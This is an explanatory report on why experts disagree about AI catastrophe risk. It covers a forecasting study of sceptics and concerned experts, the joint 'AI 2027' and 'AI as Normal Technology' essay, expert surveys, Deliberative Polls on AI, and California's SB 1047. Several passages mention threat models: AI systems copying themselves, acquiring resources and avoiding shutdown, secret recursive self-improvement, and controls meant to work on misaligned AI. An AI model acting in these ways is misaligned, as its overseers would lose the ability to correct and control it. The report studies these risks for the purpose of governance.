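The AI study followed a larger 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying, and others that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

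Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these suspicions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject and were likely to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Because the researchers picked people for their disagreement and their ability to argue, the two medians don't show what experts in general think.

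The project ran through April and May 2023. The sceptics first read essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested, and most of them attended question sessions with experts. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

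The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. They also asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
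| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were paying attention. So the sceptics' arguments explain little of even the small convergence in the table.

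The participants understood one another. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written about its own view. The sceptics thought the probability of extinction was low because many things would have to go wrong together, while the concerned participants thought survival itself would require many things to go right. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to expect extinction, after hundreds of thousands of years of human survival, or to expect people to live safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

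The estimates are much closer over a thousand years, for a question about very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being. Many sceptics therefore expected powerful AI and thought it could do terrible harm, but they thought the world would change slowly. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high". If many sceptics think like this, the gap between the two groups' estimates is a poor guide to the rules each would accept.

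### Looking for the crux

The researchers called a question a "crux" if its answer would change somebody's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They mostly wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four questions.

For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no. For example, suppose someone puts catastrophe at 20%, a "yes" at 35%, and catastrophe after a "yes" at 28%. Their estimate after a "no" must then be about 15.7%, because the estimates after "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average 20%.

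The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR tests whether such systems could be dangerous.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the result with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. After a "yes", Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move from 0.2%, leaving them about 30 points apart. After a "no", Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Their combined forecasts put the chance of a "yes" at 22%, so on average the answer would bring them a little over one point closer, about 5% of the original gap.

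No question came close to explaining most of the disagreement. The best one was whether METR would find these abilities, and any narrowing of the disagreement would probably come from METR not finding them. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR did find them, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group would become slightly less worried if several years passed without such a finding.

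Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted researchers in alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

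Two of the quick questions were about practices that safety advocates have asked for. The concerned group thought it 80% likely that by 2030 the American government would require testing before deployment, and the sceptics thought it 10% likely. But such a law would not change either group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the concerned group's median to 9% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.09%.

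Participants mostly treated an event as a clue to what else had happened in the world. A testing law might reassure them because it would make AI safer, but also alarm them because it would suggest that something had frightened Congress into passing it. So their forecasts don't mean that both groups thought testing was useless, and nobody asked them whether they would support the law. The quick forecasts were also unstable. One question was about two incidents in which AI killed increasing numbers of people. When the concerned group spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes, their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe after such incidents fell from 37% to 17%.

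In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute assessed 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so accuracy does not so far favour either side of the argument about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Specialists had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. As the 2030 questions resolve, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

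### Two accounts of the future

The joint essay came out of a dispute over two works published in April 2025. One of them, *AI 2027*, is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose team includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research, and progress then accelerates very quickly. The authors expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, possibly through superintelligence.

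Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the other work, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through similar stages: better models, then useful products, then early adoption, and finally a reorganisation of work that takes decades.

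In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. That leaves many opportunities to intervene, they say, so "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development". They also think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. Kokotajlo and his colleagues disagree with nearly all of this.

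The same guide warned that a middle position between the two works could easily be incoherent, because each depends on its own theory of how technology changes society. Narayanan and Kapoor thought common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs. They added that even the easy measures would be very hard to carry out, and that if these failed, there was little hope for the radical ones.

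### How the joint essay came about

The two sides had already argued in public in June, when Kokotajlo debated Narayanan on the Bankless podcast episode *AI DEBATE* (2025). In July, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

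Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) came out in November in the magazine Asterisk.

This process was almost bound to produce more agreement than the forecasting study. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants had to keep answering a fixed question, while the essayists could leave out anything they disagreed about. The number of points in the essay is therefore weak evidence of how close their views are. The wording is better evidence, because people with opposing expectations checked every sentence.

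### What they expect and what they want done

The first five points are forecasts. Two of them concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. The authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology before strong AGI arrived, and that the world would stop being normal if it arrived within the next decade. They also agreed that:

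- AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and strong AGI would probably not arrive before that year.
- AI would matter at least as much as the internet.

The *AI 2027* team only just accepted the forecast for 2029. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

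The sixth point is partly a practice. All of them thought alignment was unsolved, and concluded that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if it is. The tenth is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which is the point an accelerationist would accept most easily. The remaining points contain most of the specific practices:

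- Nobody should give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
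- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside researchers should have "safe harbours", meaning protection from legal action or loss of access when they test a system in good faith.
- Governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry, evaluate models and respond.
- Rapid self-improvement should not take place in secret, and governments should look out for it.

The two sides reached some of these practices for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team thinks it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once it has been rigorously shown to be aligned or under adequate control, but they think that is a long way off. For them, the rule about critical systems is a temporary precaution against AI that might turn on people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI, and deciding how to use it, to remain human work. They also worry about AI being unreliable.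 In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan said that for now an AI agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and fit for high-stakes work, but not all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor see controls that don't depend on alignment as a large part of the solution. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think these controls work for weaker systems but will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they regard alignment as essential.

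The essay gives only one reason for transparency and audits, which is that they help to make development safe. But the two works suggest different uses for the information. *AI 2027* predicts that the dangerous acceleration will start when a company automates its own research, so it is important to know how close each company is to doing that. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust long-range prediction and want better measurement of the present, so that institutions can respond to effects that nobody foresaw. Government expertise would help with both, because officials could notice a sudden acceleration and organise defences that AI companies cannot provide themselves.

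The clearest difference is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *AI 2027* forecasts an "intelligence explosion" of rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to slow it down, though they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Both sides think that doing it secretly would be dangerous because nobody outside could oversee it. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, since they accept the same prohibition but disagree about what it would prevent.

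### How much the agreement shows

The essay fails the first of the four checks because no accelerationist took part. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform the world quickly, but they don't want to speed it up. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) presents them as opponents of both AI's boosters and its doomers. None of the essay's authors spoke for people who think that delay kills people, that rules protect incumbents, or that a powerful regulator is itself the main danger.

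*Why They Disagree*, a working paper that compares the arguments of "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman podcast, notes that the two groups remain divided even though both want AI to benefit humanity and both want to avoid catastrophe.

The essay is still somewhat useful here because Narayanan and Kapoor share accelerationists' belief that the speed of AI development is not the main thing to worry about, yet they want compulsory disclosure and outside audits. An accelerationist who rejects these practices must therefore have some further reason, such as their cost or the power they give regulators.

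Some breaches would be easy to recognise, such as a developer having no outside auditor during training or a country having no law that protects whistleblowers. "Autonomous control" is harder to recognise. If an AI recommends which applications a government office should refuse, and a tired official approves every recommendation, the official is formally in control but the AI in effect decides. The essay does not settle such cases. Secret self-improvement would be hard for outsiders to detect because the company would be hiding it.

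Several of the practices would burden developers. Auditors would need access to unfinished systems, and safe harbours would prevent companies from threatening researchers who embarrass them. Disclosure could be the greatest burden. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, has proposed tracking how much AI speeds up work inside the laboratories, but 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* points out that companies may not want to share such figures. The *AI 2027* team and the Princeton researchers would bear few of these burdens, which made it easier for them to agree.

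They barely discussed enforcement. They wrote that developers "should be required" to be transparent about safety measures, and they hoped that legislators would pass sensible laws. But they named no regulator, penalty or means of blocking a release, and they didn't say what should happen if an auditor found something alarming. Anyone drafting a transparency law would have to settle these questions, and the two sides might well disagree about them. Narayanan and Kapoor could be content with a law that made companies publish information, while the *AI 2027* team might see it as a first step towards restraining development.

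### What 2026 did to the forecasts

All the authors had expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The forecast made no exception for mathematics, where AI's results had already put it in doubt by July 2026. In the keynote published that month in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan acknowledged that AI might have produced a few creative results, especially in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan argued that AI was still much better at checkable work than at work that needs open-ended creativity.

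The authors had also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long, until strong AGI arrived. This now looks doubtful. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* said America's leading laboratories were already automating large parts of their research and engineering, and predicted that AI would raise each one's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. But software engineering fits the authors' expectation that automating one part of a job would leave another part as the bottleneck. Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code, which AI speeds up, was only about a third of the work. Deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result still needed at least as much human effort as before.

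Other shared forecasts have done better. AI has largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, as all of them thought it might. The forecast that AI would remain unreliable also has some support. Narayanan reported in AI as Normal Technology that accuracy had risen sharply over about two years of model releases, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Nobody can yet judge the forecasts about strong AGI and flight bookings.

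Both sides chose measures they thought sensible whatever the timeline, so most of the agreed practices do not depend on how quickly AI advances. An audit, for example, is as useful if progress is slow as if it is fast. The rule about critical systems depends more on events, because it applies to current AI and each improvement makes it more tempting to hand over control. But better performance alone would not meet the *AI 2027* team's condition for relaxing the rule, since a capable system can still be misaligned.

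The rule against secret self-improvement has become much more urgent as the laboratories automate their own research. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that AI research would be automated from end to end, which he called a "reluctant view". Anthropic is one of the companies trying to automate it.

In a July keynote, Narayanan took the possibility seriously but pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. At one extreme, an AI proposes many small changes to its own design and keeps those that pass an automatic test, which Narayanan considers little more than an old technique for tuning software. At the other, it replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. Anyone writing a law against doing this in secret would have to decide where between these extremes a company must start reporting, and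 the two sides have not agreed on that.

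## Asking experts and the public: surveys and Deliberative Polls

The joint essay could leave out anything its writers disagreed about. This is harder in a survey, because everyone gets the same questions and a researcher can count who accepts each practice. What the count means depends on who answered and how specific the questions were.

### Fifty practices for AI laboratories

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk. By AGI labs they meant companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that are trying to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental work. Fifty-one experts (55.4%) replied. About half worked at these labs, and most of the others were at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

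The experts rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). A majority agreed with 49 of them, and the average statement had 85.2% support. Seven had 98% support, which means that roughly all but one person agreed. They said that laboratories should:

- assess the risks of a powerful model before releasing it
- test it for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people
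- commission audits by third parties before release
- commission external "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses
- restrict who can use the model and how
- monitor how people use it and how it affects society
- review research for possible harms before publishing it

Experts disagreed most often (16.2%) with the statement that laboratories should not release models much more capable than any that already exist. It averaged only 0.6, and it is one of the few statements on the list that would directly slow laboratories down. Telling a government before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.9. Laboratory staff averaged 0.5 on this statement and academics 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Experts did strongly support some burdensome practices, such as reporting accidents to governments and other laboratories (1.7) and pausing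 development if a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities (1.6).

Most of the statements were worded as loosely as "models should be tested before release". The median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, or at most 22 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording had increased agreement, but they didn't mind because they wanted a list of ideas that others could make concrete.

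Some of that has since happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several frontier developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks since 2023, many of which include red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks differ on details that the 2023 statements left open: how often to test, which results should cause alarm, and whether the response might include deleting a model or only pausing its development.

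The larger problem is that hardly any accelerationists took part. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their record in AI safety and governance. Of the 51 respondents, 33 agreed to be named. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and none is a prominent accelerationist. Laboratory staff were more favourable to the practices overall than academics (1.54 against 1.16), but this is weak evidence of support among the people who build AI, because many of the named laboratory staff worked on safety or governance. Nobody asked the respondents how fast they thought AI should develop.

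Later surveys have not filled this gap. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, grouped as safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, but mainly about why they were or weren't worried. A person's job is also a poor guide to whether they are a safety advocate or an accelerationist, since an engineer at a frontier developer could be either.

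### How a Deliberative Poll works

The public is easier to sample than accelerationists, but many people have never thought about the questions. Someone who first hears about third-party audits from a pollster will usually give an answer, but it may change by the next day. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988 to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue and discuss it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers have run more than 150 Deliberative Polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

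Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the population and ask these people for their views.
2. They invite the sample to a weekend of discussion and send everyone a briefing with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue checks it for accuracy and balance.
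3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the researchers assign them at random. A trained moderator draws out quiet people, restrains talkative ones and makes sure that the group hears every major argument.
4. Each group writes questions for a panel of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. At the end, participants answer the original questions again.
6. In many polls, a control group that takes no part in the discussions answers the questions as well.

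The control group shows how much of a change in opinion is due to the deliberation. Suppose support for compulsory audits rises by 12 points among the participants and by 5 points in the control group, perhaps because an AI accident was in the news. The deliberation then accounts for about 7 of the 12 points.

Participants in Deliberative Polls learn something about the issue. Before a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, 16% of participants knew how the proposal would let a prime minister remove the president, and afterwards 73% did. Fishkin and Luskin report that the participants who know most at the end of a poll account for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion.

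Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree, and often don't, but Fishkin and Luskin found that they come closer to agreeing about what the disagreement is. If the options are no audits, voluntary audits and compulsory audits, most people who see them as running from lax to strict have a favourite and like the others less the further they are from it. Someone who ranks no audits first, compulsory audits second and voluntary audits last has a different scale in mind. If enough people do this, a majority can prefer no audits to voluntary ones, voluntary audits to compulsory ones, and compulsory audits to none, which leaves no clear majority preference. Deliberation increases the share of people whose rankings fit a single scale, at least on less familiar issues.

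### What the AI polls found

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run several Deliberative Polls on AI, most of them with Meta, which calls them Community Forums.

| Date | Where | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | How chatbots should treat users |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | Nearly 900 | AI agents, which act on a user's behalf |
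| October 2025 | United States, plus a separate Colorado sample | 254 | A Colorado law on automated decisions |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | About 550 | AI glasses and other wearables |

The 2023 forum put 38 proposals to its participants and had a control group of 1,108. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the results before and after the weekend. One set of proposals was about whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service. The table shows the percentage in favour.

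| A chatbot should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| If the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

In all four countries, discussion reduced support for doing this without telling people and increased support for the version that gave them the most control.

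The results on disclosure were more mixed. After the discussions, no more than 5% of participants in any country thought it unnecessary for a chatbot to tell users that it is a bot, but no option for when to tell them won a majority in any country. The most popular was a single notice when someone first registers, which reached 49% in Germany and 39% in the United States. The share of Americans who wanted a notice with every answer fell from 34% before the discussions to 19% after.

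Participants in the 2024 forum, which also had 1,033 people in control groups, were positive about AI agents but wanted to keep control of them. They were less comfortable with an agent that completed tasks on its own without making this clear, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

The wearables forum came closest to asking about enforcement. Among its 319 American participants, support for letting users decide when AI glasses process their surroundings and record rose from 72.5% to 85.5% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Opposition to glasses that monitor constantly and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, and opposition to having no rules for their use in public rose from 47.9% to 64.5%.

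A majority of participants rejected having no rules, but they were much less sure who should make them. After deliberation, 38.9% would let governments decide how people can use the glasses in public, 23.9% would let companies decide, and 67.9% thought people should decide for themselves, guided by social norms. Some distrusted the government's motives and competence, and others doubted that anyone could enforce a rule. They were happier with rules from an institution they knew, and 80.4% thought a workplace or school should set the rules on its own premises.

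Some of these shifts are smaller than they look. Support for government control in public rose by 7.3 points, but the share of people with no opinion fell by 7.4 points, and the average rating hardly changed. People who had been undecided formed an opinion, and few others seem to have changed their minds.

Six companies took part in the industry-wide forum on agents: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, both nonprofits, were among the groups that checked the briefing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask people about cultural norms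 instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose over the weekend from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. Support for controls rose at the same events, so most participants evidently thought people could like AI and still support limits on it.

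The participants in these results may not represent their countries. Fishkin and Luskin insist on random samples, but the 2023 forum used volunteers from the online panels of the polling company YouGov, which weighted the answers to match each country's population. In the United States, YouGov interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. The lab invited 968, and 393 finished. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested in them, and weighting by age or education does not correct for this. The control group came from the same pool of interested people, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than the claim that either represents the country.

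The companies also had a large say in the subject. The twelve topics of the 2023 forum included offensive jokes and romantic relationships with chatbots, but not dangerous capabilities, outside testing or published safety plans. The October 2025 poll was about an actual law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a discussion of the duties of companies whose software helps make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. But that law covers predictive algorithms rather than the generative models that worry safety advocates most.

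### Whether discussion makes people more extreme

Sunstein, who argued that people can agree on particulars while disagreeing about principles, also criticises group discussion. He argues that members of a group tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards, which he calls group polarisation. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* uses the example of a jury deciding how much to punish a large company for seriously injuring a child. The jurors' median figure before they talk is $1 million. If they already lean towards severity, the theory predicts that they will agree on a higher figure.

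This can happen even when everyone is honest. In a group that mostly favours severity, most of the arguments people hear will be for severity. Sunstein (2000) also cites evidence that members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging consensus. If he is right, a change of opinion in a Deliberative Poll may show only which way the groups leaned at the start.

Fishkin and Luskin replied with data showing that about half the small groups in their polls had moved towards the nearer extreme and about half had not, roughly what one would expect if there were no general tendency either way. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, later checked 21 Deliberative Polls and found no routine or strong polarisation. They also looked for two related problems, group members becoming more alike and socially advantaged members pulling everyone towards their own views,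 and found little of either.

The reply is convincing for Deliberative Polls, though it would be more so if it came from researchers who had not helped develop the method. But it doesn't refute Sunstein's more general point. In a Deliberative Poll, random assignment puts people with different views in the same group, the briefing includes arguments that none of them might have thought of, and the moderator makes sure the group discusses those arguments. A meeting of ten accelerationists, or an online forum for safety advocates, has none of these protections.

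### Ordinary polls about AI rules

Conventional polls have asked more directly about the rules that divide the camps. They are easy to slant, since a pollster who mentions only bioweapons will get a different answer from one who mentions only start-ups. In September 2024 two opponents, Daniel Colson and Dean Ball, tried to avoid this bias by writing the questions together. Colson runs the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, supports AI development and opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to adopt safety protocols and undergo audits.

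AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a poll of 1,018 likely California voters. After a short description with an argument from each side, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was 68% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. With a fuller set of arguments, overall support was 54% and opposition 28%. When the pollsters listed prominent supporters and opponents, support was 48% and opposition 33%. The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 15 across these versions, so the first figure overstates how settled people's views were.

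Colson and Ball agreed on a fair way to poll Californians about the bill, but the poll could not settle their disagreement over the bill.

By September 2026, pollsters were asking about the speed of AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of the voters in one poll thought AI was moving too fast. A poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September, reported in *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% gave priority to safety in AI and 12% to innovation. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety.

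These numbers are reasonable encouragement for safety advocates, but we can learn little from them about which practices people support. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast has not said what should change. Asking people to choose between safety and innovation also assumes that the two conflict, and the American participants in the Deliberative Polls did not seem to think so.

### Why averages mislead

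A high overall percentage can hide the complete opposition of a small group. Polis, an online discussion tool, has a way of measuring support that takes account of this. People write short comments on a topic and vote on one another's, and the software sorts the voters into groups with similar voting patterns. It then gives each comment a score for what The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* calls group-informed consensus. For each group, the calculation is:

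(agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

Multiplying the results for all the groups gives the score. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from counting too much. A group with no votes gets 1/2, and a group with a single vote in favour gets 2/3 instead of 1.

Suppose that 80 safety advocates and 20 accelerationists vote on two proposals.

| | Safety advocates in favour | Accelerationists in favour | Overall support | Score |
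|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 0.21 |
| Proposal B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |

For proposal A, the safety advocates' figure is 77/82, or 0.94, and the accelerationists' is 5/22, or 0.23. Their product is 0.21. For proposal B, the figures are 57/82, or 0.70, and 15/22, or 0.68, and their product is 0.47. Proposal A wins an ordinary vote because there are four times as many safety advocates, even though four-fifths of the accelerationists reject it. Proposal B scores higher when the figures are multiplied because it has clear majorities in both camps, and a low figure for any group lowers the whole score, however small the group is.

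The score also has limitations. A third proposal, supported by 76 safety advocates but only 10 accelerationists, would also score 0.47, even though half the accelerationists had not supported it. Anyone using the score should therefore look at each group's figures too. The score also shrinks as the number of groups grows, so it is useful for comparing proposals within a discussion but not across discussions.

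The scores depend on how the software groups people, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If it put all 100 people in one group, proposal A would score 0.79 and proposal B 0.70, and A would be ahead again. On a site used by the general public, the main division might be between people who like using AI and people who don't. The few accelerationists would then be part of a larger group, and a high score wouldn't show whether they supported the proposal.

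### Polling the camps themselves

Public support for a practice doesn't show that safety advocates and accelerationists agree on it. Most people belong to neither camp, so a random sample of a few hundred will contain few committed members of either, and its majority could support a rule that every accelerationist rejects. Such a majority may persuade legislators to act, but it would have outvoted the accelerationists without persuading them, as happened in the local votes against data centres.

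None of these surveys and polls sorted people into safety advocates and accelerationists and compared their answers about the same list of practices, though others may have. The 2023 forecasting study did have two opposed groups, but they were defined by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and they forecast what would happen rather than saying what they would support. JUST Capital (2025) surveyed 98 institutional investors and analysts, 111 executives and more than 2,000 American adults, so one project can reach quite different groups, but not all investors or laboratory staff are accelerationists.

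A poll of the two camps would be cheap compared with a Deliberative Poll. Recruitment would be the hard part, because neither camp has a membership list and people who answer surveys about AI governance tend to favor it. The pollster could ask respondents whether development should be faster or slower, and keep recruiting until both groups were large enough. It would also help to word each practice in two ways, for instance that developers should commission an outside audit and that an outside auditor may block a release. If each person saw only one version, chosen at random, the difference between the answers would show how much enforcement reduces support in each camp.

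A July 2026 paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a similar survey of AI experts in the United States and China, asking what they think the risks are and which remedies are most promising. According to the paper, experts would currently give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but the survey might still reveal unexpected agreement.

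## From a vetoed safety bill to transparency laws: SB 1047 and SB 53

Colson and Ball's poll was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers legally responsible for trying to prevent AI catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing about the same dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, and many of the same companies and campaigners argued over both. The differences between the bills are therefore a good guide to which practices developers and investors would oppose and which they would tolerate.

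### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to models made by retraining one of these on a large scale, at a cost of over $10 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

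Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harms. The developer would then have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent those harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model or used it for work inside the company. The bill did not define reasonable care exactly, but a court could have considered how closely the developer followed its protocol and whether the protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

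From 2026, SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor could not have blocked a release. The developer would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the state attorney general could have challenged that decision in court and sought penalties, damages or an order to stop. The bill was therefore much stronger than a promise to test models before release, but weaker than a law that lets an outside body block a release.

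In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger TheZvi summed up most of the bill's requirements as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it." This fairly describes the protocol but leaves out the ban on risky releases and the liability, which alarmed investors.

### Objections to the bill and objections to California

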